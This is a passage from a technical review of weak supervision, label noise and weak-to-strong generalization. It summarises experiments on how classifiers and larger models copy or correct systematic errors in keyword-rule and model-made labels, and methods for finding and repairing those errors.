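| AG News | 4 | 16.3% | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, fine | 17 | 25.7% | 68.2 | 64.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2 | 28.4% | 71.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 79.6 |
| NYT news, fine | 26 | 31.8% | 73.0 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |

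Selecting labels by ordinary confidence was worse than no selection on four of the six datasets, and it was 27 points worse on the fine-grained NYT news. Seed deletion scored 4.6 to 8.7 points higher than no selection on four datasets. It made little difference on AG News and on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews.

The weak result on the film reviews matters because that dataset is the most similar to the restaurant reviews. The seed words labeled only 990 of the 10,662 film reviews, and a typical labeled review is 26 tokens long. Words throughout a document usually indicate its topic, but a short review that uses "great" sarcastically may contain little else that reveals the writer's opinion.

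Selection can also work without deleting words. LOPS, which keeps the labels a classifier learns earliest, scored 94.6 on the coarse NYT news dataset, but on AG News it scored 79.5, worse than no selection.

### Deleting words at random

Someone who receives a labeled dataset may not know which words triggered the labels. Dong and colleagues therefore also tried deleting most words at random. This helps if the deletion removes every seed word and leaves at least one word that points to the true class. If each word disappears with probability *p*, the chance of that is

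*pˢ* × (1 − *pᶜ*)

where *s* is the number of seed words in the document and *c* the number of other words that indicate its class. The first factor is the chance that all the seed words disappear, and the second is the chance that not all the informative words do. The best deletion rate is (*s*/(*s* + *c*))^(1/*c*).

A typical labeled AG News item has one seed word and an estimated 27 informative words. Deletion succeeds when it removes the seed word and leaves something informative. Deleting half the words succeeds 50% of the time, because the seed word remains the other half of the time. Deleting 98% succeeds only 41% of the time, because often nothing informative is left. The best rate is 88%, which succeeds 85% of the time. For the much longer articles in the fine-grained NYT news, the best rate is nearly 99%, which leaves about a dozen words of a typical article and succeeds 98% of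 the time.

The forty-minute-wait review shows the method's limits. It has two trigger words, "great" and "friendly", and arguably only two words that reveal the complaint, "forty-minute" and "wait". Even at the best deletion rate for this review, 71%, the method succeeds one time in four.

The estimate of *c* is probably too high, since it counts every word except stop words such as "the" as informative. But the best deletion rate depends only weakly on *c*, and in the experiments accuracy did peak at rates of around 90% or more.

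Random deletion did better than seed deletion on four datasets, so it must do something besides hiding the seed words. In a further experiment on the newsgroup posts, the researchers deleted words at random but always kept the seed words. Accuracy was significantly lower than with fully random deletion, although this spared only one or two words per document. In another experiment on the same posts, they deleted the seed words first, and deleting further words at random then improved accuracy only slightly. Most of the benefit of random deletion therefore comes from hiding the seed words, and a smaller part from reducing overfitting in general.

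Random deletion depends on the error having a trigger that deletion can remove. Dong and colleagues also tried it on labels from X-Class, which assigns classes by comparing vector representations of documents and class names, and found no significant improvement.

### Early stopping and noise-robust training

Well before this experiment, researchers had noticed that methods for coping with wrong labels worked better on artificial errors than on real ones. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of error in text. For artificial errors, they flipped labels at random in AG News and in IMDb film reviews. For rule-made errors, they used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages, that keyword lists had labeled. For example, the lists assigned "Africa" to headlines that name an African country or capital.

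The researchers used held-out examples whose labels contained the same kind of errors to decide when to stop training, before the network memorised the mistakes.

| Data and errors | Training labels that are right | Accuracy, trained to the end | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, random | 60% | 84.5% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| AG News, random | 30% | 43.8% | 85.5% | 94.4% |
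| IMDb, random | 60% | 65.1% | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Yorùbá, keywords | 67% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| Hausa, keywords | 50% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 83.6% |

When the label errors were random, early stopping produced a classifier far more accurate than its labels, even with 70% of the labels wrong. When the errors came from keyword rules, early stopping improved accuracy by less than a point, and the classifier was slightly less accurate than its labels.

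The training losses may explain why. Early stopping works only if the model learns the correct labels before the wrong ones. When it halted training on AG News with 70% random errors, the wrong labels had much higher losses than the correct ones, and ranking examples by loss separated the two with a ROC-AUC above 0.9. On the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, the separation was much weaker because BERT had learned correct and wrong labels at similar speeds.

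Zhu and colleagues also tested four methods designed for wrong labels. The best gained less than 4 points over plain early stopping on data with random errors and less than 1.5 points on data with keyword errors. Some methods lowered accuracy. Co-teaching, in which two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other to train on, reduced accuracy on Hausa from 47.0% to 31.7%, even though the researchers gave the method the true error rate.

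This comparison is less controlled than the one Dong and colleagues made, because AG News has 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set has 2,045, and the languages differ too. In the Hausa data, most headlines labeled "Nigeria" belong to another class, so random flips with the same confusions between classes would also have done damage. Yorùbá is a fairer test because the right label is still the most common one for every class, and early stopping still barely helped. But the Yorùbá set has only 1,340 training headlines, so its size could explain some of the difference from AG News.

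Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, tested more methods on the same headlines. The most successful was CETA, which trains two classifiers on one shared network and learns mainly from examples on which they agree. It raised accuracy by 2.3 points on Hausa and 3.4 on Yorùbá, where the gaps between keyword and clean labels were 36 and 12 points. Averaging several BERT models raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Yorùbá but lowered it by 0.6 on Hausa, as expected if the models all learned the same mistakes. Removing the training examples with the highest losses lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on Yorùbá, probably because those were not the examples the keywords had mislabeled. Agro and Aldarmaki got 48.1% from co-teaching on Hausa, so the collapse that Zhu and colleagues saw may have been caused by their settings.

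Experiments in which researchers construct the errors and vary only where they fall support the same conclusion. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that errors depending on an example's features are the hardest kind to learn from. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, placing errors in the most harmful way significantly reduced accuracy on synthetic data even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

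### How often does a trained model repeat its labeler's mistakes?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model repeats its labels' mistakes or makes different ones at the same rate. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) measures this most directly. Large language models, mainly gpt-oss-120b, found the names of people, places and organisations (or, in one dataset, diseases and chemicals) in text and marked their type, and much smaller models were trained on these labels.

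The researchers prompted the large model to label the test sentences as well as the training sentences. For each error a trained model made on the test set, they could then check whether the large model had also made a mistake at the same place.

| Error by the trained model | Share where the large model also erred |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name, or too much | 81.1% |
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
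| Marked something that is not a name | 63.4% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |

These are shares of the trained model's errors, not the large model's. But the two models' F1 scores were within about 3 points of each other on the four datasets, so they probably made similar numbers of errors. If so, the trained model repeated somewhat more than half of the large model's mistakes, corrected the rest, and made about as many new ones as it corrected.

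Some names are hard for any model, so a model trained on clean labels would also have made some of the same mistakes. Merdjanovska and colleagues do not report the overlap for such a model. But difficulty explains only part of the overlap. On OntoNotes, a large dataset with 18 types of name, the same model reached an F1 of 82.0 when trained on clean labels and 65.5 when trained on the large model's labels.

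Their experiments also include labels from other sources for one set of sentences. Comparing the quality of each source's labels with the score of the model trained on them gives a rough idea of which sources' errors a model can correct.

| Source of the training labels | F1 of the labels | F1 of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Weak supervision | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Crowd workers | 63.3 | 67.3 |
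| Distant supervision (automatic matching against existing resources) | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best prompt | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| No wrong labels | 100 | 94.8 |

The labels were scored on the training sentences and the models on the test sentences, so differences of a point or two mean little. The models trained on the two automatic rule-based sources scored almost the same as their labels. The model trained on crowd workers' labels scored 4 points higher than its labels, perhaps because different workers make different mistakes, which leaves more for the model to average out. That gain is still a small part of the distance to 94.8.

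Training methods meant to resist wrong labels again helped little. With the smaller of the two models that Merdjanovska and colleagues trained, four existing methods all scored within a point of ordinary training on every dataset. Their own method, which ignores labels that look suspect and treats missed names separately from other errors, gained 0.8 to 2.0 points with that model, depending on the dataset. As with the oracle for seed words, training on only the correct labels brought the model close to one trained on clean data, but identifying those labels required the true ones.

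### When end models did correct their labels

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on eight WRENCH datasets, most of which use simple rules as labeling functions. They tested five training methods, from plain fine-tuning to elaborate schemes for handling wrong labels. All five beat the weak labels when the researchers used examples with clean labels to choose the training settings and the stopping point. When they used weakly labeled examples instead, the models barely beat the weak labels and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

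This is consistent with the 2022 result that early stopping works with wrongly labeled held-out examples. For random errors, clean held-out examples improved accuracy by less than half a point, except at the highest error rates. For the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, the difference was 1 to 2 points, which is enough to determine whether a model beats its labels when it has only a few points to gain.

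The amount of pretraining also mattered. The 2023 paper compared the standard RoBERTa with versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words, training each on the weak labels. With little pretraining, the models fitted the weak labels faster than the true ones and struggled to be more accurate than the weak labels at any stage. The standard model's early predictions matched the true labels better than they matched the weak labels, but further training pulled them toward the weak labels. Extensive pretraining can make the general pattern behind the labels easier to learn at first than the list of keywords. The model's advantage over the weak labels then depends on someone knowing when to stop training.

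The same researchers then trained the models on a few clean examples, varying how many had clean labels that matched the weak ones. Performance was best when about half matched and fell substantially when more than 70% did. So the useful examples were those that contradicted the rules, which is further evidence that the models had learned the rules' mistakes.

With more than 10 clean examples per class, fine-tuning directly on those examples worked better on most datasets than using them to decide when to stop training a weakly supervised model. The weakly supervised models did correct some of the mistakes in their training labels.

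Classifiers also seem to do better relative to their labels when seed words cover more of the documents, though not reliably. On the fine-grained NYT news, the seed words covered 63% of the collection and were right on 68.2% of the documents they labeled. The classifier trained on all those labels scored 73.0%, and because the articles are long, it had many other words to learn from. On Rotten Tomatoes, where seed words covered 9% of the reviews, the labels were 71.6% right and the classifier scored 71.4%. But on the coarse newsgroup posts, with 43% coverage, the classifier scored 7 points below its labels. These comparisons are rough because the classifier also has to handle documents without seed words, which may be harder.

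### How far the results carry

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text and from models about the size of BERT or RoBERTa, and most of the rules are keyword lists. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks for weak supervision often use simplistic tasks and poorly written labeling functions, so their results may not carry over to real projects. Carefully written functions would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to remove than those caused by a keyword like "windows", because a function that checks several conditions has no single word to delete.

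Evidence on larger models is still indirect. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that replacing 5% of a language model's pretraining data with random noise raised its loss by only 0.2%, and that training did not collapse even at 20%. This fits smaller models' tolerance for random errors. However, the noise was in the text, not in labels, and the experiment included no errors that follow a rule.

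*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a benchmark for detecting unsupported statements by language models, with clean labels and four sets of noisy ones. One noisy set comes from weak supervision, two imitate annotators' mistakes, and one contains random flips. The benchmark could make direct comparisons easier, because researchers can train the same model on each set, as Dong and colleagues did with seed words.

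## Do weak models pass on their systematic errors to stronger ones?

A weak supervisor can be a trained model instead of a set of rules. For example, researchers can fine-tune a large model on thousands of examples labeled by a smaller one. The small model's mistakes have no visible trigger like the word "windows", but they can still be systematic, because a trained model gives similar texts similar labels. The large model usually has far more pretraining than the small one, so its features may already separate right answers from wrong ones.

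In experiments, strong models trained on a weak model's labels copy some of its mistakes and correct others. The share they copy depends heavily on how easily they can predict the mistakes from the input.

### Copying in the 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern for most later work. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels, as an estimate of the best it could do. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

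gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on true labels − supervisor)

On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about a tenth of it. The models were from the GPT-4 family and are several generations old, so the exact figures are dated.

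Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students had limited data and trained for only a few passes through it, but they still began to copy their supervisors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass. On the text tasks, choosing the stopping point with true labels recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than choosing it with the supervisor's labels. In the theory of Oh and colleagues, early correction is also followed by later damage.

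Students also agreed with their supervisors on more test examples than the supervisors got right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 examples and the student agrees with it on 78. At most 70 of those agreements can be on correct answers, so the student repeats at least eight of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign of imitation, but it could also happen because both models find the same examples hard. If a student trained on true labels made only ten mistakes, and the supervisor made the same ten, the two would agree on 80 examples.

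Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. But in a two-class task, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so the trend is partly another measure of larger students' higher accuracy. It is also consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that more pretraining helped with rule-labeled text.

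Burns and colleagues reduced copying with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss against the supervisor's label) + α × (loss against the student's own prediction, rounded to a definite label)

The weight α grows during the first part of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few settings, students matched the true labels more often than they matched the labels they had trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary training.

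Other ways of discouraging imitation, including stronger weight decay, dropout and updating only a small part of the network, brought no significant improvement. Burns and colleagues also found no improvement on the text tasks they tried when they rewarded students for giving consistent answers to rephrased text, though they did not tune these methods carefully. The neighbour theory of Lang and colleagues suggests that rewarding consistency should limit copying.

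### Varying how easy the mistakes are to imitate

The clearest evidence on copying comes from an appendix in which Burns and colleagues varied only the supervisor's errors. One set of tests used linear classifiers on frozen features from a language model, applied to science questions. The supervisor had access to only some of the features, while the student had access to all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly.

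| Labels the student trained on | Result |
|---|---|
| The limited supervisor's predictions | Student little better than the supervisor |
| True labels with random flips, equally accurate | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| The limited supervisor's predictions with random flips added | Student about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |

The dataset in the last row contains both kinds of error. The student averaged out the random flips but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes, as Li and Cai's theory would predict for a student that can represent all of a supervisor's error.

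Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole language models on labels with matched error rates but different patterns of error. The share of the gap recovered varied widely with the pattern. Students overfitted much faster to errors made by flipping the labels of the longest texts than to a weak model's natural mistakes. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's verdict, so the student could copy it by reading one word. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average is not reliably different from zero.

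A stronger model evidently imitates a weak model's natural mistakes more easily than random label flips, but less easily than a verdict written in the prompt. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes could be easier to imitate than a small model's, because future models will probably have detailed representations of how people behave.

Copying may also increase with the amount of labeled data. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which the student's advantage over the supervisor eventually shrank toward zero as supervisor-labeled examples were added, even when the student was much more capable.

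### A supervisor trained on a different mix of examples

A supervisor can pick up systematic errors from its own training data. For minority examples like the cows photographed away from pasture, Liu and colleagues give formulas for how the student's advantage depends on the share of these examples in each model's data.

In their theory, the true answer depends only on core features, such as the animal's shape. Both models can also use group features, such as the background, and the stronger student needs fewer of them. The supervisor's errors come from fitting noisy labels on a limited sample. The result is simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then:

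supervisor's error = *k* + (*t* − *ℓ*)² × *s*

student's error = 1 + (*u* − *ℓ*)² × *s*

Here *ℓ* is the minority share in the supervisor's labeled data, *u* the share in the student's unlabeled data, and *t* the share in the test data. The number *k* is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses, so it is at least 2. The number *s* measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's features, relative to the spread within each group.

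The student's error depends on the difference between *u* and *ℓ* because that difference determines whether the supervisor's mistakes about backgrounds cancel out on average. When the supervisor labels a mix like its own training data, they do, and the student filters them out. On a different mix, they leave a net error that looks like part of the signal from the animal itself, so the student learns it.

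The following example uses *k* = 2, *s* = 25 and a balanced test set (*t* = 50%).

| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 50% | 6.00 | 5.00 |

In the second row, the student does worse than its supervisor, which happens with these shares whenever *s* exceeds 12.5 × (*k* − 1). The last two rows show that if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, the student does better with data that is unbalanced in the same way than with balanced data.

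If the two models represent the groups similarly, the student's advantage shrinks, and the best minority share for the student's data can move away from the share in the supervisor's data.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets, with ten pairings of five pretrained vision models. They froze the models and trained only a final classification layer. In Waterbirds, 5% of the original training images show a water bird on a land background or a land bird on a water background. BFFHQ links age to gender in photographs of faces, BG-COCO links cats to indoor scenes and dogs to outdoor ones, and ImageNet-9 links objects to backgrounds.

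When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's gain over its supervisor in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and pairing. When the supervisor had learned from the original unbalanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data to 50% reduced the gain in 32 of 40. The supervisor stayed the same in these comparisons, so the students became less accurate in those 32 cases.

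### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for mismatched data that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority:

1. Train the student on the supervisor's labels as usual.
2. Keep only the examples on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on those, using a loss that penalises it less for confidently contradicting a label.

The loss is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability the student gives the supervisor's label. If *p* is 1%, the usual cross-entropy loss is 4.6, while this loss with *q* = 0.7 is about 1.4.

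The table shows the average relative improvement in accuracy over ordinary training on the supervisor's labels, so a rise from 60% to 66% counts as 10%. The worst group is the one on which the student is least accurate.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, unbalanced student data: all examples | Same, worst group | Unbalanced supervisor, balanced student data: all examples | Same, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
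| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases. On Waterbirds, the method also beat the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, by 5 to 6 points of relative improvement on all examples and 3 to 4 points on the worst group. Liu and colleagues chose the share of examples to keep and the value of *q* by grid search. They mention setting aside part of the balanced, correctly labeled test images for validation, so the gains may depend on having some clean labels.

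Both steps contributed, but selection mattered far more when the bias was in the supervisor. In that setting, using all the examples lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, whereas using the ordinary loss lowered it by 1 point or less. The selected examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and both models nearly always labeled them correctly. The method therefore works mostly by discarding the examples that the supervisor gets wrong. That makes the student less biased, but it adds no correct labels for the minority group.

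### Similar mistakes and smaller gains

A student can correct its supervisor only where the two would otherwise differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy implies. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. An earlier measure, error consistency, subtracts that chance agreement:

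similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA, a measure introduced by Goel and colleagues, counts them as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each is right on 60, both are right on 50, and both are wrong on 30. Error consistency is 0.58 whether or not the wrong answers match. If each model puts all its probability on the answer it picks, CAPA is 0.66 when all 30 wrong answers match and 0.15 when none do.

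They then repeated Burns and colleagues' experiment with open models, pairing four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 two-class tasks. The less similar the supervisor and student were before training, the more the student improved on its own starting accuracy, not its supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Much of it reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, and controlling for that gap weakens the correlation to −0.35.

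That remaining correlation is weaker evidence than its significance level (*p* < 0.01) suggests. Similarity varied mostly between tasks, not between pairings on the same task, so the 180 training runs are closer to 15 independent observations. Goel and colleagues also dropped three other weak supervisors after seeing that students trained on their labels sometimes got worse. The result therefore applies to supervisors that start out more accurate than their students. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the gain also shrinks as the models' features become more alike.

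Goel and colleagues also divided the test examples by whether the supervisor was right and whether the large model would have been right after training on true labels.

| Supervisor | Large model trained on true labels | Accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% |

The second row is the closest available measure of the errors passed on. When the supervisor was wrong but the large model was capable of the right answer, the student was wrong 28% of the time. Some of these errors weren't copied, because training on a different random half of the data changes about 10% of predictions, and probably more on hard examples. The same error rate was 44% on the examples the student had trained on.

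### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

Goel and colleagues compared 130 open models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

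*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a separate 2025 study, also found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. It notes a weakness in such measures, including CAPA, which is that they assume all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Some wrong options are closer to the truth, and better models may choose those more often. Two capable models could then make the same mistake without sharing any particular flaw.

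*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates chance agreement separately for each question. It uses the wrong answers of all the other models in its sample to estimate how often two models would pick the same wrong option by chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends the evidence to forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Earlier work typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers may have been in the training data barely changed the models' average. But forecasting inflates these correlations. If three good forecasters all give an event a 20% chance and it happens, they share a large error even though none of them made a mistake.

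These studies don't settle what is happening with weak supervisors and strong students. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, but a supervisor and its student differ in accuracy by design. The trend they found would reduce the benefit of weak supervision only if it also held between small models and large ones.

### Trained supervisors compared with rules

Whether labels come from keyword rules or a trained model, errors of the same frequency can do very different amounts of damage, and clean labels help in deciding when to stop training. Repairs designed for keyword rules transfer less well to trained models. Deleting the trigger word works for keyword rules, but a trained model's mistake usually depends on a combination of features that no one has written down. This may be why random deletion failed on the vector-based labels that Dong and colleagues tried.

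Selecting confident examples, by contrast, often failed on seed-word labels, but in the image experiments of Liu and colleagues, the confident examples were nearly all correct. The supervisor's confidence is a less useful guide than the student's. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident, which helped when its labels were about 60% accurate but not once they reached 70% to 80%.

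Unlike keyword rules, trained supervisors may have learned from much of the same text as their students. This can help, since pretraining on human writing may make correct answers easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues list that as a reason their results could be too optimistic. To test it, they used an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy to supervise a model pretrained on unlabeled images. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same model trained on true labels, so a student's improvement over its supervisor does not depend entirely on human text.

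Shared training data can also give both models the same mistakes. On examples that both the supervisor and the large model trained on true labels got wrong, the student was right only 12% of the time, about what random variation between training runs would produce. The confidence loss cannot help on these examples, because it trains the student further toward its own wrong answer.

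## How can shared errors be found and repaired?

People can deal with shared errors by writing functions that are less likely to fail together, tracing a wrong prediction back to the votes behind it, rewriting the functions, or dropping labels that look wrong. Most of these repairs need some examples with true labels, and they work best on the kinds of error found in those examples.

### Functions that use different evidence

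EXPONA, the system in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, generates three kinds of labeling function. A language model writes keyword rules from a description of the task. The other two kinds are small classifiers that use either word frequencies or a pretrained model's representation of the whole text, and abstain when they are not confident enough. EXPONA uses a labeled set, about 1.5% of the data in most experiments, to train the classifiers and estimate every function's accuracy. It discards functions that are less than 90% as accurate as the best of their kind, then generates replacements until it has 20 of each kind.

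Different kinds of evidence help most where keyword rules abstain. One Yelp reviewer complained that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still listed opening hours. The review contains no obvious praise or blame, and the rules from two earlier systems abstained on it. EXPONA's classifiers correctly labeled it negative.

The table gives the end model's F1 on three tasks. Massive sorts short requests into 18 types.

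| Functions | IMDb reviews | Comments on finance | Massive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules only | 73.9 | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| Word-frequency classifiers only | 74.0 | 51.4 | 59.5 |
| Whole-text classifiers only | 69.8 | 55.3 | 50.6 |
| All three | 74.8 | 61.2 | 59.8 |

Combining the three kinds of function beat the best single kind by 3.6 points on the finance comments and by less than a point on the other two tasks. But on Massive, going from 20 to 40 functions of each kind lowered label quality, which the paper attributes to correlated functions that create a false consensus.

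EXPONA's classifiers can also share a blind spot because they all learn from the same few labeled examples, 87 in the finance task. One sarcastic comment thanked Google and Facebook stocks for "a nice reversal", and EXPONA labeled it neutral because most functions abstained or voted neutral. If the labeled set contains no sarcastic complaints, the classifiers can't learn sarcasm from it, and the accuracy filter can't detect the problem. The filter can even make the problem worse by removing the only rule that handles sarcasm. If the best keyword rule is right 90% of the time, EXPONA drops a rule that is right 80% of the time.

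*SALUS* builds variety into its labeling functions without human labels. Four language models each write a database query for a question, and 44 functions then check the benchmark's reference query. Some compare its results with those of the models' queries, others compare the structure of the code, and a third group checks the reference query against the question's wording, where "how many" should usually lead to a count. The average correlation between votes was 0.567 within a category and 0.081 across categories.

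On 298 hand-checked questions, the full system found wrong reference queries with an F1 of 91.9. Removing the structural functions lowered F1 by 4.4 points, the largest drop from removing any single category. Removing both the structural functions and those that compare results lowered F1 to 64.7, so either category could largely make up for the loss of the other.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that the functions err on different examples, partly because it measures votes, not errors. If the two labels are equally common, two functions that are each right 80% of the time and err independently have a vote correlation of 0.36, because both follow the true label. An average of 0.081 may therefore mean that many of the functions are only slightly informative.

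Two labeling functions can share a blind spot even when the correlation between their errors is low. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and both are wrong on every example in a group that makes up 2% of the data. If their other errors are independent, the correlation between their errors is only 0.08.

*SALUS* has a blind spot of this kind. It caught 127 of 134 reference queries that were simply wrong, but only 4 of 7 errors that came from inconsistent data. In one case, two tables recorded the creation dates of the same posts but had different numbers of rows. All four language models query the same flawed database, so they may all agree with a wrong reference answer. Seven cases are too few to estimate the detection rate, but adding functions built on the same four queries would not remove their shared dependence on the flawed database.

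### Tracing a wrong prediction to its votes

Once someone finds a wrong prediction, they need to know which labeling functions caused it. Retraining the end model without each vote in turn would show this but take far too long. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, estimate the answer from a single trained model.

Their method first splits the training loss into a part for each vote. On the pleased-husband review, Mood and Service vote positive and General votes negative, so a majority vote gives the review a two-thirds chance of being positive. If *p* is the end model's probability that the review is positive, the loss is

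−⅓ log *p* − ⅓ log *p* − ⅓ log(1 − *p*)

with one term for each function. Snorkel's label model multiplies odds instead of adding votes, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an additive model that gives nearly the same labels. They then calculate, for each term,

influence = −(gradient of the loss on the wrong prediction)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the vote's term)

A gradient lists how fast a loss changes as each of the model's weights changes. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it accounts for how much a change in the weights would raise the loss on the other training data. A positive influence means that counting the vote more heavily in training would make the wrong prediction worse. Adding up a labeling function's influence over all its votes gives its total contribution to the mistake.

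In one experiment, the labeling functions were image classifiers trained on different styles of picture, including sketches, paintings and clip art. The end model misclassified a photograph of a dog as a golf club. The most influential training image was the same whether the labels came from Snorkel or Dawid-Skene. It showed another dog and was labeled as a golf club. But the most influential labeling function was the clip-art classifier with Snorkel and the painting classifier with Dawid-Skene.

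With majority vote, the most influential image was also a dog, and its label was 100% golf club, so every function that voted on it was wrong. Under majority vote, functions that make the same mistake on an image have identical loss terms and influence scores for that image. Tracing can therefore reveal a shared error, but it does not single out one function to fix.

Tracing needs only one prediction that someone knows to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also used a validation set to find harmful terms, deleted them and retrained the model. With majority-vote labels, this reduced the average test loss over 13 datasets from 0.779 to 0.506, while deleting whole training examples reduced it to 0.660. The loss fell from 0.502 to 0.398 on Yelp reviews, but only from 0.501 to 0.494 on IMDb reviews.

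Deleting terms this way can miss a rare blind spot because the score is an average over the validation set. Service's vote on the forty-minute-wait review trains the end model to treat "friendly" as praise, which is right for most reviews. If sarcastic reviews are 1% of the validation set, the harm to them may not outweigh the benefit to the rest. Calculating influence separately for a group avoids this, but only if someone already suspects that the group is affected.

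### Rewriting functions with a few clean labels

Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, repair the functions themselves. Seed deletion hides a misleading word from the end model, whereas their system, RuleCleaner, changes the vote that the word triggers:

1. Take a small set of labeled examples, half of which the label model gets wrong.
2. Find the smallest number of votes to change so that enough functions vote on each example, enough of those votes are right, and each function is right often enough. Li and colleagues recommend setting all three thresholds at about 70%. An integer program, a standard method for optimising over whole numbers, finds the changes.
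3. Treat each function as a decision tree. Where one branch contains examples that now need different votes, add the test that best separates them, such as whether a review contains a certain word. Repeat until every labeled example gets its planned vote.
4. Run the new functions on all the data and refit the label model.

In the paper's example, a function votes positive on any product review containing "star" or "stars", which is right for "five stars" and wrong for "one star". The repaired function votes negative if the review also contains "one". This corrects a whole class of mistakes, but the new function would presumably mislabel "five stars, the best one I've owned".

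The second step targets shared errors directly by requiring most votes on each labeled example to be right. Suppose the labeled set includes the review about the forty-minute wait. With three functions and thresholds of 70%, all three must vote negative, so Service and General have to reverse their votes and Mood can no longer abstain.

The third step is less reliable. If the noodle review is the only other labeled review containing "friendly", then "wait", "oh" and "them" all separate the two reviews equally well, but only "wait" is likely to be useful on other reviews.

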